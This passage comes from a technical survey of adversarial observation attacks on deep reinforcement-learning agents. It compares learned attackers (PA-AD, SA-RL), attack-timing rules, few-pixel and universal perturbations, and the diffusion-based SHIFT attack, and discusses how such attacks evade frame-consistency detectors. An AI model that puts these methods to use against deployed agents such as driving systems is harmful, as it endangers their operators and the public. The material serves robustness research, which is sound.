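An attacker who knows the victim's policy and the environment's dynamics can solve this MDP directly. Otherwise, the attacker can learn a policy for it with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. This requires only the true states, the rewards and the ability to alter what the victim observes, not the victim's weights. Russo and Proutiere also point out that a different reward gives a different attack. For example, the attacker can receive its reward when the victim enters certain states, or in proportion to the energy a controlled machine uses.

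Each altered observation is a possible action for the attacker, which makes too many actions for a DQN, since it needs one output per action. Russo and Proutiere therefore used DDPG, whose actor outputs a perturbation. A fixed final layer shortens the perturbation to length ε if it is longer than that.

For a victim that doesn't randomise, they derive an identity that simplifies the learning:

attacker's Q(s, ŝ) = −Q̃(s, π(ŝ)),

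where Q̃ is the victim's Q-function under attack. The value of showing ŝ depends only on the action that it causes. Two very different perturbations that lead to the same action are therefore worth exactly the same. An attacker who can see the victim's actions can learn a value for each of a few actions instead of one for each possible image.

### Tests of learned attacks

Russo and Proutiere compared their learned attack with the worst-action gradient attack of Pattanaik and colleagues. They used CartPole, two versions of Mountain Car and a spacecraft-landing task. Some of the victims were deep recurrent Q-networks (DRQNs), which add a layer that retains information from earlier observations. The table gives the average loss of return at a budget of 0.05 for the victim that the attacker trained against.

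| Task and victim | Gradient attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, DQN | 14.5% | 49.9% |
| Mountain Car, DRQN | 8.2% | 16.8% |
| CartPole, DQN | 6.3% | 16.5% |
| CartPole, DRQN | 4.7% | 13.8% |
| Continuous Mountain Car, DDPG | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| Lunar lander, DDPG | none (0.4% gain) | 17.9% |

The learned attack did at least twice as much damage as the gradient attack in every row, even though the gradient attack uses the victim's network. Reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to find the strongest attack, so that attack may do even more damage.

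Russo and Proutiere say that their attacks transfer well to other victims trained on the same task. Their CartPole results support this, with an average loss of 16.8% across all three DQN victims. But in Mountain Car the average loss across the three was 28.5%, which implies a loss of about 18% for the two victims the attacker had not trained against, only slightly more than under the gradient attack.

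The victims with memory lost less reward in both tasks. Russo and Proutiere had expected this, because a victim under attack no longer observes the true state, and earlier observations can help it infer that state. However, they tested only one recurrent victim per task. They also found the DDPG victims harder to attack and suggest this is because their actions vary smoothly with the observation. The DDPG victims performed different tasks from the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness.

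The argument for smoothness rests on a bound like the one behind the deviation objective. If an attacker can change the victim's action probabilities by a total variation of at most α in any state, the value lost is at most

2α · (max|R| + γ · max|V|) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, this bound is 20,000α if the victim's values can reach 100, but only 2,180α if they never exceed 10. For a DQN, it is as uninformative as the earlier bound.

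For Pong, Russo and Proutiere avoided having to choose a whole image by reducing each frame to four numbers, two for the position of the ball and one for each paddle. The attacker could move one of these by one pixel, so it had only a few choices at each step and could itself be a DQN. After about 500 episodes of training, it had lowered the victim's score from the maximum to nearly the minimum. The attacker altered a few pixels in a single frame, whereas the attack of Huang and colleagues changes all four frames. The method requires knowing which features matter, and in many environments they are much harder to extract than in Pong.

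The effect of planning is easier to see in a grid of 36 cells. The agent loses 1 per step until it reaches one of two opposite corners, and the attacker can make it believe that it is in a neighbouring cell. Under the optimal attack, the agent never reached a corner when starting from 27 of the 34 other cells. The same happened from 26 cells under the worst-action attack and from only 10 under the preferred-action attack. The worst-action attack is almost as good as planning in this task, probably because an agent that keeps moving away from its goal never arrives. The grid also has no state that looks valuable to the agent but becomes a trap once the attacker intervenes.

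Single-step gradients can still help a learning attacker explore. In another Mountain Car test, Russo and Proutiere sometimes mixed the gradient towards the victim's least likely action into the attacker's random exploration. The average return fell from −103 without an attack to −135 under a gradient attack, −163 under a learned attack with random exploration alone, and −174 with the gradient added. They warn that an attacker who always follows the gradient learns an attack suited to the unperturbed policy. They therefore used the gradient at only 35% of steps and gave it more weight where the victim strongly preferred one action. The improvement depended heavily on these settings.

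### Learning the perturbation directly

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* applies the same idea under the name SA-RL. The attacker is a neural network that maps the true state to the altered observation. Its reward is the negative of the victim's reward, and training treats the victim and the environment together as a black box.

Sun and colleagues call this formulation optimal because the best policy in the attacker's MDP is the strongest attack. However, training may not find that policy. Against an Atari agent, the attacker has to output 28,224 numbers at every step, and its only feedback is the reward that follows. Most changes to those numbers don't alter the victim's action, so the attacker learns nothing from them. After 5 million frames of training per game, SA-RL lowered the DQNs' reward hardly more than random noise did.

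### PA-AD: a director and an actor

The identity that Russo and Proutiere derived suggests that the attacker can solve a smaller problem. If only the induced action matters, the attacker can learn which action to induce and use gradients to find the perturbation. Sun and colleagues split the attacker this way in their policy adversarial actor director (PA-AD). A learned director outputs a target action, and an actor, which needs no training, computes the perturbation.

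Against a deterministic victim, the actor's task is

g(â, s) = the ŝ in B(s) that maximises π(â | ŝ) − max π(a | ŝ), with the inner maximum over a ≠ â.

Here â is the target action, and for a DQN π is the softmax of the Q-values. This is the margin between two actions again, with a chosen target and with probabilities in place of Q-values. It is positive exactly when the victim takes â. One step of the attack runs as follows:

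1. The director observes the true state s and names a target action â.
2. The actor takes a gradient step on the observation to raise the margin of â, within the budget.
3. The victim acts on the altered observation, collects a reward r and moves to the next state s′.
4. The director stores (s, â, −r, s′) and updates its policy with any reinforcement-learning algorithm.

Against an Atari agent, the director thus chooses among at most 18 actions. If the perturbation can't induce the named action, the victim takes a different one, and the director learns from the result, so it doesn't need to calculate separately which actions it can induce. In the two-step example, it would learn to name R in the first state and the wrong action in the second.

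#### What the optimality theorem assumes

Sun and colleagues prove that, for any victim and any budget, an optimal director together with the actor produces the strongest attack. For a deterministic victim, the proof starts from the action that the strongest attack makes the victim take in each state. Some permitted observation must give that action a positive margin. The actor looks for the observation with the largest margin, so the one it finds also has a positive margin and leads to the same action. A director that names this action in every state therefore reproduces the strongest attack.

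The proof thus requires an optimal director and an actor that finds the largest margin exactly. It also assumes a finite number of states, and the actor needs the victim's weights. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that deep reinforcement learning usually doesn't find the best policy in a large environment. They describe their result as the optimality of the formulation, so it doesn't guarantee that a trained attacker will be optimal.

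The condition on the actor can also fail in practice, because the implementation takes a single FGSM step. In the three-action example with a budget of 0.1, suppose the director chooses C. One scaled-gradient step on the margin gives δ ≈ (0, 0.052, 0.085), which changes the Q-values to about 0.45 for A, 1.11 for B and 0.94 for C, so the victim takes B. The margin compares C only with A, its leading rival on the unaltered observation, and the step uses part of the budget on the second input, which promotes B. The exact solution is δ ≈ (0, −0.034, 0.094), which puts C about 0.21 ahead of both A and B.

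A director paired with this one-step actor could not make the victim take C by choosing C as the target, however long the director trained. Repeated gradient steps would solve the problem. Replacing the margin with the cross-entropy towards the target, which Sun and colleagues mention as a practical substitute, would also work, because a single step on the cross-entropy induces C here.

#### Victims that sample their actions or control robots

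If the victim samples its actions, an attack can raise the probability of several actions at once, so the director specifies a direction in the space of action probabilities instead of a single target action. The actor then moves the victim's policy as far in that direction as the perturbation budget allows, consistent with the theorem on outermost policies. This makes the actor's problem harder to solve, so Sun and colleagues maximise a weighted sum of the distance moved and the agreement with the specified direction.

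For continuous actions, the director outputs a target action, such as a set of joint torques, and the actor brings the victim's action as close to it as possible. Sun and colleagues tested this version on simulated robots trained with PPO. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes.

| Robot and number of inputs | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 11 | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
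| Walker, 17 | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah, 17 | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant, 111 | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Both learned attacks, SA-RL and PA-AD, reduced reward more than Robust Sarsa in every task. Robust Sarsa trains its critic on episodes without an attack, so the critic's values don't account for later perturbations. PA-AD had its largest lead over SA-RL on Ant, the task with the most inputs, as one would expect if the size of the attacker's problem limits SA-RL. SA-RL was stronger on HalfCheetah.

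Some of PA-AD's lead may come from how its attackers were selected. Sun and colleagues searched over its training settings and reported the strongest of 50 trained attackers, while for Robust Sarsa they reported the best of 30 value functions. PA-AD also uses the victim's weights, which SA-RL does not need. Against DQNs in seven Atari games, PA-AD reduced average scores more than any of the single-step attacks did.

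### Making the victim follow a chosen policy

An attacker that wants a particular kind of behaviour rather than the lowest possible return can fix a target policy in advance and, at each step, make the victim take the action that this policy would take in the true state. PA-AD's actor solves the same single-step problem, but here the target actions come from a policy that doesn't depend on the victim.

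Behzadan and Munir called this policy induction, and used it against a DQN that was still learning. Their attacker trains a policy on a reward it chooses, then perturbs the learner's observations so that the learner takes that policy's actions. The attacker computes the perturbations on a replica of the learner's network, as in other black-box attacks. The learner's weights change throughout, so the attack falls outside the fixed-victim setting of the SA-MDP.

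*CopyCAT* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2020) controls a trained agent with constant perturbations. For each action, the attacker prepares one perturbation in advance that should make the victim take that action whatever the current frame shows. During play, the attacker adds the perturbation for the action that the target policy would take. This requires no gradient computation at test time, but the attack loses some strength because a constant perturbation can never do better on a given frame than the best perturbation computed for that frame within the same budget.

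The attacker's target may also be a state instead of a policy. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin and colleagues, 2017) describes how to lure an agent to a designated state. The attacker plans a route there with a generative model, then chooses perturbations to make the victim take the planned actions. The plan's quality depends on how accurate the model's predictions are. In the framework of Russo and Proutiere, an attacker could pursue the same goal without a predictive model by earning a reward whenever the victim reaches the target state, but it would have to practise on the victim first.

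*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses policy-following to minimise return, in two stages. The attacker first trains a deceptive policy to collect as little reward as possible when acting directly in the environment. An attacker with expert knowledge can also write this policy by hand. In the second stage, the attacker perturbs the victim's observations to minimise the total variation distance between the victim's action probabilities and those of the deceptive policy. Because the deceptive policy is now fixed, this stage is a targeted attack like those on image classifiers.

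The method uses the deceptive policy's Q-values to estimate the victim's Q-values under attack. This amounts to assuming that the victim will follow the deceptive policy from then on, which the paper calls an optimistic assumption. Unlike the victim's ordinary Q-values, these estimates include later attacks, but they assume that all of them succeed. In the two-step example, the deceptive policy takes R and then the wrong action, and the attack leaves the victim with 0.

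The same plan fails if the budget is too small to change the action in the second state. The attacker lets the victim take R but cannot change its next action, so the victim collects the full 6, when forcing L would have limited it to 5. The formal problem avoids this by allowing only deceptive policies that permitted perturbations can induce, but a policy trained by acting freely in the environment may not be one of them. PA-AD's director learns from the actions the victim takes, so it can learn that the attacker cannot change the action in the second state. A deceptive policy can be reused against any victim in the same environment, while a director may need new training for each victim, because the actions it can induce depend on the victim's network.

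## Keeping perturbations small, rare and hard to notice

The perturbation budget determines which actions an attacker can induce, so even a well-chosen target is useless if the permitted changes are too small to reach it. An attacker can choose to limit the size of each change, the number of frames or pixels altered, or the computing time, and an attack that meets one of these limits may exceed another.

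### A hard limit or a size penalty

Most attacks on DQNs set a hard limit, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and don't penalise the size of δ within it. FGSM therefore moves every input by the full ε, even where a tenth of that would change the action. Carlini and Wagner instead put the size of δ into the objective and minimised it. In the three-action example, an attacker who does this needs only about a ninth of the 0.1 limit to change the action, while one who takes scaled-gradient steps uses all of it each time.

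A penalty on perturbation size sets no maximum. If the victim strongly prefers one action in some frame, the solver may return a large perturbation there, and a single conspicuous frame can expose the attack. A hard limit prevents such large perturbations, but the attack then fails in some frames. Using the same limit for every attack also makes their objectives easier to compare.

*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) describes an attacker that looks for the smallest change that makes the policy take an action the attacker has chosen. The solver stops once every input differs from its original value by at most 0.007, just under two grey levels, so the change is small but may not be the smallest possible.

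### What each norm permits

Three hypothetical changes to a four-frame Atari observation show how much the choice of norm matters. The first raises every value by one grey level. The second moves a 2-by-2-pixel ball, which is 0.6 brighter than its background, to another place in all four frames. The third turns one black pixel white in one frame.

| Change | Max norm | Euclidean norm | Sum norm |
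|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by one grey level | 0.004 | 0.66 | 111 |
| Ball moved in all four frames | 0.6 | 3.4 | 19 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The faint overall shift is the smallest of the three under the max norm and the largest under the sum norm. Under a tight max-norm limit, an attacker can add faint noise to the whole image but cannot move, erase or draw anything visible. Under a sum-norm limit, the attacker can add small objects, such as the false ball in Huang and colleagues' Pong example. The Euclidean norm falls in between. With a Euclidean budget of 0.66, the attacker could change a 4-by-4-pixel patch in one frame by 42 grey levels instead of making the faint overall shift.

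None of these norms depends on where the changes are or what they depict. A perturbation that moves the ball by a few pixels has almost the same norm as one that scatters the same changes at random, but only the first shows the victim the ball in the wrong place.

### Changes smaller than one grey level

An 8-bit grey image stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. When these values are scaled to between 0 and 1, one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.0039. Rounding to the nearest level removes any perturbation smaller than half a level, about 0.002.

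Rounding to 8-bit pixel values can preserve a perturbation of 1/255 under the max norm, the budget that Zhang and colleagues use, but it erases one of 0.001, the budget at which Huang and colleagues often halved their agents' returns. For budgets between 0.002 and 0.0039, rounding can push a perturbation over the budget, for example by turning a change of 0.003 into a full level of 1/255. The smallest useful max-norm budget for an 8-bit image is therefore 1/255.

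This argument doesn't apply to every norm. Rounding doesn't affect an attacker who uses a sum-norm budget to turn a few values from black to white. An attacker who alters the raw screen may also be able to produce fractions of a level. Shrinking the frame merges several raw pixels into one, so raising one raw pixel by a full level raises the merged pixel by less than a level. The fraction remains only if the software doesn't round the shrunken frame to 8 bits again.

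Budgets below 0.002 thus generally assume an attacker inside the victim's software, who alters the numbers after digitisation and before they reach the network. Nobody looks at the numbers at that stage, so hiding the change from people matters little. An attacker with this access could replace the whole observation, and a program would be more likely than a person to notice tampering. If the software stores frames in 8 bits, the program only has to check that every input is a multiple of 1/255.

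The experiments still measure how close an agent's ordinary observations are to ones that would change its action. They are weak evidence that someone could fool the agent by altering a screen or the scene in front of a camera, where the alteration would have to survive digitisation.

### Choosing when to attack

Many frames give the attacker little to gain. When the ball in Pong is far from the paddle, a wrong move rarely costs a point. Lin and colleagues write the timing problem as

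minimise the expected return over b₁, …, b_L and δ₁, …, δ_L, subject to Σ bₜ ≤ Γ.

Here bₜ is 1 if the attacker perturbs step t and 0 if not, L is the length of the episode, and Γ is the number of attacks allowed. There are 2^L ways to choose the steps, and each attack changes the later observations, so an exact solution is impractical. The usual shortcut is to use a simple rule to decide when to attack and to compute each perturbation separately.

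*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* uses V(s), the victim's estimate of how good the current state is, to choose which frames to perturb. The attacker perturbs a frame only when V(s), computed on the original frame, exceeds 1.4. Against an A3C agent playing Pong, with a budget of 0.001, this rule perturbed about 120 frames per episode. Perturbing every tenth frame regardless of V(s) affected a similar number, about 125, but did far less damage.

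A high value means that the agent has much to lose, but not that its next action matters. If the ball has already passed the opponent's paddle, the state is valuable whatever the agent does. Lin and colleagues instead measure how strongly the victim prefers one action to another:

c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s).

The attacker perturbs the observation when c(s) reaches a threshold β. For a DQN, π is the softmax of the Q-values at temperature T = 1. The perturbation pushes the victim towards its least preferred action, so the attack uses the worst-action objective with an added timing rule.

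Lin and colleagues found that attacking an average of 25% of steps in five Atari games reduced the reward as much as attacking every step. They tried many values of the threshold β and reported the lowest attack rate that matched the full attack. An attacker who cannot practise on the game first would have to guess β.

For a DQN, a good threshold also depends on the scale of the rewards. In the three-action example c is 0.13, but it would be almost 1 if the Q-values were 100 times as large. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by attacking when the raw gap between the highest and lowest Q-values is among the largest in the episode so far. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 doesn't change which steps have the largest gaps.

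Both rules measure the loss from the worst action, which the perturbation may be too small to cause. With a budget of 0.02, the three-action victim can lose at most 0.1, although the gap between its best and worst actions is 0.4. The steps with a large gap may even be the ones where changing the action is hardest.

Even so, a timing rule can reduce the victim's return more than attacking at every step, as well as save effort. In the two-step example from the discussion of return, the gap is 1 in the first state and 6 in the second. An attacker with a threshold between these values attacks only in the second state, where it makes the victim take the wrong action, so the victim collects 0. If the attacker uses the same single-step objective at every step, the victim collects 5.

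### A few pixels, found by trial and error

*Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) limits how many pixels the attacker changes rather than how much each one changes. The attacker has no access to the weights and can only submit observations to the victim's network and read the resulting action probabilities, which for a DQN come from a softmax over the Q-values.

The objective is again the margin by which the best rival leads the originally preferred action, here computed from probabilities. The attacker maximises it with a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients:

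1. Create ten random candidates, each listing the positions of n pixels and their new values, in whole numbers from 0 to 255.
2. Run the victim on each candidate and compute the margin.
3. Keep the best fifth, and make new candidates by recombining existing ones and adding random changes.
4. Repeat until a margin is positive or the attacker has tested 400 candidates.

The attacker decides when to perturb using the entropy of the action probabilities, divided by its maximum so that it lies between 0 and 1. Low entropy means that the victim is confident, so the attacker perturbs frames whose entropy is below a threshold. The temperature problem also affects this measure. In the three-action example, the entropy is 0.99, although the worst action would reduce the victim's expected value by 40%. When Qu and colleagues raised the threshold in Pong and Seaquest, the DQNs' scores barely changed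 until the threshold was close to 1, probably because a softmax at T = 1 gives nearly equal probabilities when Q-values are close together.

In Breakout, an attacker reduced a DQN's score from 224 to 13.7 by changing one pixel in an average of six frames per game, about 1% of the average 535. A PPO agent's score also fell sharply when the attacker altered 27 frames. In Qbert, a DQN's score fell from 10,000 to 0 when the attacker could change two pixels in each frame of below-average entropy. Across the six games tested, four pixels were usually enough to ruin the agent's play.

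Breakout is an especially easy target because the agent loses one of its five lives whenever it misses the ball. Six perturbed frames are just over one per life. So few frames would probably do less damage in a game that lets the agent recover from a mistake.

A one-pixel attack can change its pixel by the full range from black to white, which exceeds any tight max-norm limit. Because the new values are whole numbers, the attack survives rounding to 8 bits, unlike one that changes every pixel by 0.001. The search is the slowest part. Running the network 400 times in sequence would take 0.16 seconds at 0.4 milliseconds per run, the speed measured for a DQN in a separate study of real-time attacks. Qu and colleagues found that the search was much faster when it started from the pixel that had worked in the previous attacked frame, and sometimes that pixel worked again without any search.

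### One perturbation for many frames

Kos and Song had similarly found that, in gradient attacks on Pong, recomputing the perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it in between was as effective as recomputing it for every frame. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extend this reuse by computing one perturbation in advance and adding it to every observation in every game.

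The attacker records one episode and keeps the states in which the victim's softmax probabilities differ most between actions. The attacker then goes through these states repeatedly to build a single perturbation pattern. Whenever the current pattern fails to change the victim's action in a state, the attacker treats the Q-values as locally linear, adds the smallest extra change that would change the action, and trims the whole pattern to fit the budget. The attacker stops when the pattern changes the action in 95% of the states, or after a fixed number of passes.

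This method has two versions. UAP-S uses a different pattern for each frame in the four-frame stack, while UAP-O uses the same pattern for all of them. A third attack averages the preferred-action gradient over many recorded states and takes the sign of the result. The table gives results for attacks with a max-norm budget of 0.01 on a DQN playing Pong. The DQN scored 21 without an attack.

| Attack | Preparation | Time per step | Average score |
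|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM on each observation | none | 1.3 ms | −21.0 |
| UAP-S | 36 s | 0.027 ms | −21.0 |
| UAP-O | 138 s | 0.027 ms | −19.8 |
| Averaged gradient | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms | −21.0 |

Reusing one pattern barely weakened the attack here, but Pong at this budget is not a demanding test, since all four attacks bring the score close to the minimum.

Tekgul and Marchal argue that FGSM is too slow for real use because it takes longer than the victim's response time of 0.4 milliseconds. They also say that it takes longer than the interval between successive states, but by their figures that interval is 67 milliseconds, about 50 times as long as FGSM needs.

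Their other, stronger argument for a fixed pattern is that a frame stays in the victim's stack for several decisions, so an attacker who computes a new perturbation for the whole stack has to alter frames the victim already holds in memory. With UAP-O, the attacker alters each frame once, as it arrives. But a defender could recover a fixed pattern by averaging many frames, which could reveal the attack.

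### Agreement between frames

Norm limits apply to each observation separately, but an observer can also check whether successive observations agree. When each observation is a stack of four frames, the same game frame appears in up to four observations, and its copies should be identical. If the attacker perturbs each stack independently, the copies differ, and comparing them reveals the attack however small ε is.

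One remedy is to limit how fast the perturbation changes. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, a study of robust training for safety-constrained agents, require

‖δₜ − δₜ₋₁‖ ≤ ηₜ, where ηₜ = ηₜ₋₁ + α · ‖δₜ₋₁‖,

and α is between 0 and 1. The limit η never falls, so the attacker may change the perturbation faster as the attack goes on. Suppose that the size of δ may not exceed 0.05 and stays at that level, and that η starts at 0.01 with α = 0.1. Then η rises by 0.005 per step. Two perturbations of size 0.05 can differ by at most 0.1, so after 18 steps the limit no longer restricts anything. This suits the study's purpose, which is to prepare agents for attacks that grow stronger over time. To model an attacker who wants to avoid flicker, a constant limit would be better.

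A reusable pattern satisfies any limit on how much the perturbation changes between steps while it is applied at every step. An attacker who perturbs only selected steps has more trouble meeting such a limit, because the perturbation jumps from zero to full size and back. Making an attack rarer can therefore make it less smooth.

Sun, Liu and colleagues tested several attacks on the game Freeway against two statistical checks for unusual jumps between frames. With a max-norm budget of 15/255, both checks detected every norm-limited attack, including a version of PA-AD that limits how fast the perturbation changes. At 1/255, they missed PGD and PA-AD but detected an attack with the preferred-action objective. Neither check detected a one-degree rotation of the whole frame, although rotation can change pixels along the edges of objects by many grey levels. The results come from one game and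 one setting of each check, but they show that a small norm is neither sufficient nor necessary to escape detection.

### Changing what the image shows

SHIFT, the attack that Sun, Liu and colleagues propose, has no norm limit and can remove pedestrians from a street scene, whereas small norm-limited perturbations leave them in place. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps.

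SHIFT replaces the single budget ε with four conditions on the false frames. A frame is realistic if it lies close to some state that the environment can produce. Its meaning has changed if the nearest such state is not the true one. It agrees with the history if that nearest state could follow the victim's recent observations. A sequence is faithful if the observations stay close to the true states. The attacker cannot check these conditions exactly, because nobody has a list of all the states that a game can produce, so SHIFT approximates them.

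Before the attack, the attacker trains the diffusion model on ordinary play to generate the next frame from the last four frames and actions. A second network, an autoencoder, learns to compress ordinary frames and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar images poorly, so its error indicates how unrealistic a frame is. During play, the attacker generates a frame in five denoising steps and adjusts it at each step in two directions:

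- to lower Q(s, π(ŝ)), where s is the true state and ŝ the false frame,
- to lower the autoencoder's error on ŝ.

The first adjustment follows the corrected worst-action objective. The diffusion model and the autoencoder take the place of the norm limit.

SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O generates each frame from the true history, so the scene stays close to reality apart from a detail such as a missing pedestrian. SHIFT-I generates each frame from the frames the victim has already seen, so it can build up a false sequence of events. In the driving example, the victim receives images of a crossing it has supposedly already passed. The table gives average returns over ten runs for ordinary DQNs.

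| Environment | No attack | SHIFT-O, all steps | SHIFT-O, 25% | SHIFT-I, all steps | SHIFT-I, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.8 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 1.2 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 6.2 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −354 | 55.0 | −318 | −326 |
| AirSim (driving) | 40.3 | 9.8 | 20.8 | 6.2 | 10.0 |

The 25% columns mean different things for the two versions. Between attacks, SHIFT-O shows the victim the true frame, while SHIFT-I keeps generating false frames consistent with its earlier ones and only stops using them to steer the victim towards harmful actions. SHIFT-I therefore alters far more than a quarter of what the victim observes, which may explain why reducing the attack rate weakens it so little.

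Changes of 1/255 per pixel are enough to reduce an ordinary DQN to the minimum score in Pong, so attacking one does not require a method as elaborate as SHIFT. SHIFT matters more against a victim that first cleans its observations with its own diffusion model, because that model can remove noise but is unlikely to remove a realistic car. In Freeway, such a victim still scored between 28.5 and 31 under the norm-limited attacks, even at 15/255, but 21.8 under SHIFT-O and 10.6 under SHIFT-I.

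The same test again shows that an attack can change more actions and do less damage. Rotating the frame by one degree changed the victim's action at 27% of steps and left it with 27.2 points, while SHIFT-O changed the action at 23% of steps and did more damage.

The evidence that SHIFT is hard to notice is less convincing. Its frames had an autoencoder error of about 1.0, compared with 3.5 for PGD at 1/255, but SHIFT explicitly minimises this error. It did no better than the small norm-limited attacks on a measure of how far brightness moves between consecutive frames. The tests used software measures instead of human observers. The victims also received single frames rather than stacks, so only a separate defence could compare the current frame with earlier ones.

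Sun, Liu and colleagues argue that existing attacks face a fundamental trilemma: they can achieve at most two of changing the image's meaning, agreeing with the history and staying faithful to the true state. With SHIFT-O, a pedestrian may vanish between frames. With SHIFT-I, the sequence looks continuous, but seeing the true scene even once would reveal the attack. Small norm-limited perturbations stay close to both the history and the true state but do not change what the image shows. The evidence for the trilemma is a comparison of current methods, not a proof that no attack can have all three properties.

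SHIFT also needs a separate diffusion model for each environment and takes about 0.2 seconds per frame, ten times as long as PGD. Sun, Liu and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but it is three times the 67 milliseconds between decisions in an Atari game at normal speed.

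## Measured strength of the objectives, and the comparison with image classifiers

Most studies of these attacks use their own victim policies and perturbation budgets, so their results are hard to compare. Sun and colleagues tested all four families of objective on the same DQNs in seven Atari games, with one max-norm budget for each game. The table gives the victims' average scores over 1,000 episodes.

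| Game | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Preferred action | Preferred action, momentum | Worst action | Deviation | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 | 52 | 88 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | −14 | 14 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 15,823 | 5,765 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 22 | 34 | 9 |
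| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 | 2,337 | 6,468 | 5,718 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 819 | 775 | 938 | 869 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 221 | 30 | 26 | 88 | 130 | 202 | 0 |

The preferred-action attack did more damage than the worst-action attack in every game except RoadRunner. The deviation attack was weaker than the preferred-action attack in all seven games, and in Boxing it did no more damage than noise. SA-RL and PA-AD both use the return objective, but SA-RL did little more damage than noise in any game, while PA-AD produced the lowest average return in every game.

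These budgets range from a twentieth to a quarter of one grey level, so rounding the input to 8 bits would erase every perturbation in the table. However, such small budgets make it easier to see differences in strength between the attacks. At 1/255, the preferred-action attack already reduces an ordinary DQN to −21 in Pong, the lowest possible score, so a stronger attack could not reduce it further.

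With 1,000 episodes per result, most of the differences are too large to be due to chance. PA-AD's 33-point lead over the momentum attack in Seaquest is an exception, because its standard error is about 38 points. But the reported spreads measure variation between episodes, not between victims trained from different starting weights.

The ranking of the attacks also depends on the kind of victim. Sun and colleagues ran the same attacks on agents trained with A2C, a policy-gradient method closely related to A3C. In Seaquest, with a budget of 0.005, the deviation attack cut the A2C agent's score from 1,752 to 46, while the preferred-action attack cut it to 356.

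### Possible reasons for the ranking

The budget may have been too small to make the policy choose the worst action. In the three-action example, the preferred-action step succeeded at a budget of 0.02, but the worst-action step changed nothing. Wang's tests on PPO agents fit this explanation. Their budget was 4/255, at least 15 times those used here, and the worst-action attack was the stronger of the two in all three games. But the attacked agents also differed, and Sun and colleagues do not report how often each attack produced its target action.

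The basic preferred-action attack did better with less computation: it took one FGSM step, whereas the momentum, worst-action and deviation attacks each used ten iterations. However, if the worst-action attack's iterations only tried different step lengths along one gradient, as in Pattanaik and colleagues' search, they could not correct a poor direction.

The worst-action attack had uneven effects in RoadRunner, where the victim's average score was 5,765 with a standard deviation of 12,331. Scores in this game can't be negative, so most episodes probably ended with scores near zero and a few with high scores.

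One likely problem with the deviation attack is that it reaches a peak of KL divergence where the victim is only more certain of its preferred action, which does no harm. The table gives only scores, so confirming this would require the softmax probability of the preferred action before and after each perturbation.

SA-RL seems to fail because it has to search for a whole image at each step, while PA-AD's director chooses only an action. In Sun and colleagues' CartPole tests, where the observation has only four numbers, the two attacks reached the same result, but PA-AD was faster. Yet SA-RL also did poorly in Mountain Car, which has only two inputs. It lowered a DQN's reward to −128, while PA-AD lowered it to −199.45, close to the minimum of −200. Sun and colleagues attribute this to Mountain Car's sparse rewards, which give a learning attacker little feedback.

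SA-RL is also sensitive to its training settings. On the simulated Walker robot, Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings for each learned attack. Only one SA-RL combination reduced the robot's return to between 1,000 and 2,000. Most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, about the same as without an attack. With PA-AD, about 10% of the combinations reduced the return to between 500 and 1,000, and another 10% to between 1,000 and 2,000. A failed run of SA-RL is therefore weak evidence against the return objective.

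PA-AD's lead comes from both planning and training. Its director trained against each DQN for 5 million frames, almost as long as the DQN's own 6 million, while the single-step attacks had no training. A useful control would be an attacker that tries every target action at each step and keeps the result with the lowest Q-value. It would have the same access to the network but would not plan, so PA-AD's remaining lead over it would show what PA-AD gains from its training.

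### Later comparisons

The table dates from 2021, and PA-AD does not always come first in more recent tests. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a DQN playing Breakout. The next table gives average scores over ten runs. In the black-box tests, the attackers computed their perturbations on a substitute agent.

| Attack | White-box | Black-box |
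|---|---|---|
| None | 355.8 | 355.8 |
| FGSM | 34.3 | 118.3 |
| Lin and colleagues' timed attack | 57.7 | 68.3 |
| PA-AD | 46.4 | 98.5 |
| Two-stage attack with a deceptive policy | 6.4 | 43.7 |
| AAT | 6.6 | 28.3 |

When the attacker had access to the DQN's weights, FGSM did more damage than PA-AD. FGSM also did more damage than PA-AD to the A3C, TRPO and PPO agents in the same game. When the attacker did not have the weights, PA-AD did more damage to the DQN than FGSM did, and the timed attack moved from last place to third. A ranking from white-box tests therefore may not hold for an attacker with less access.

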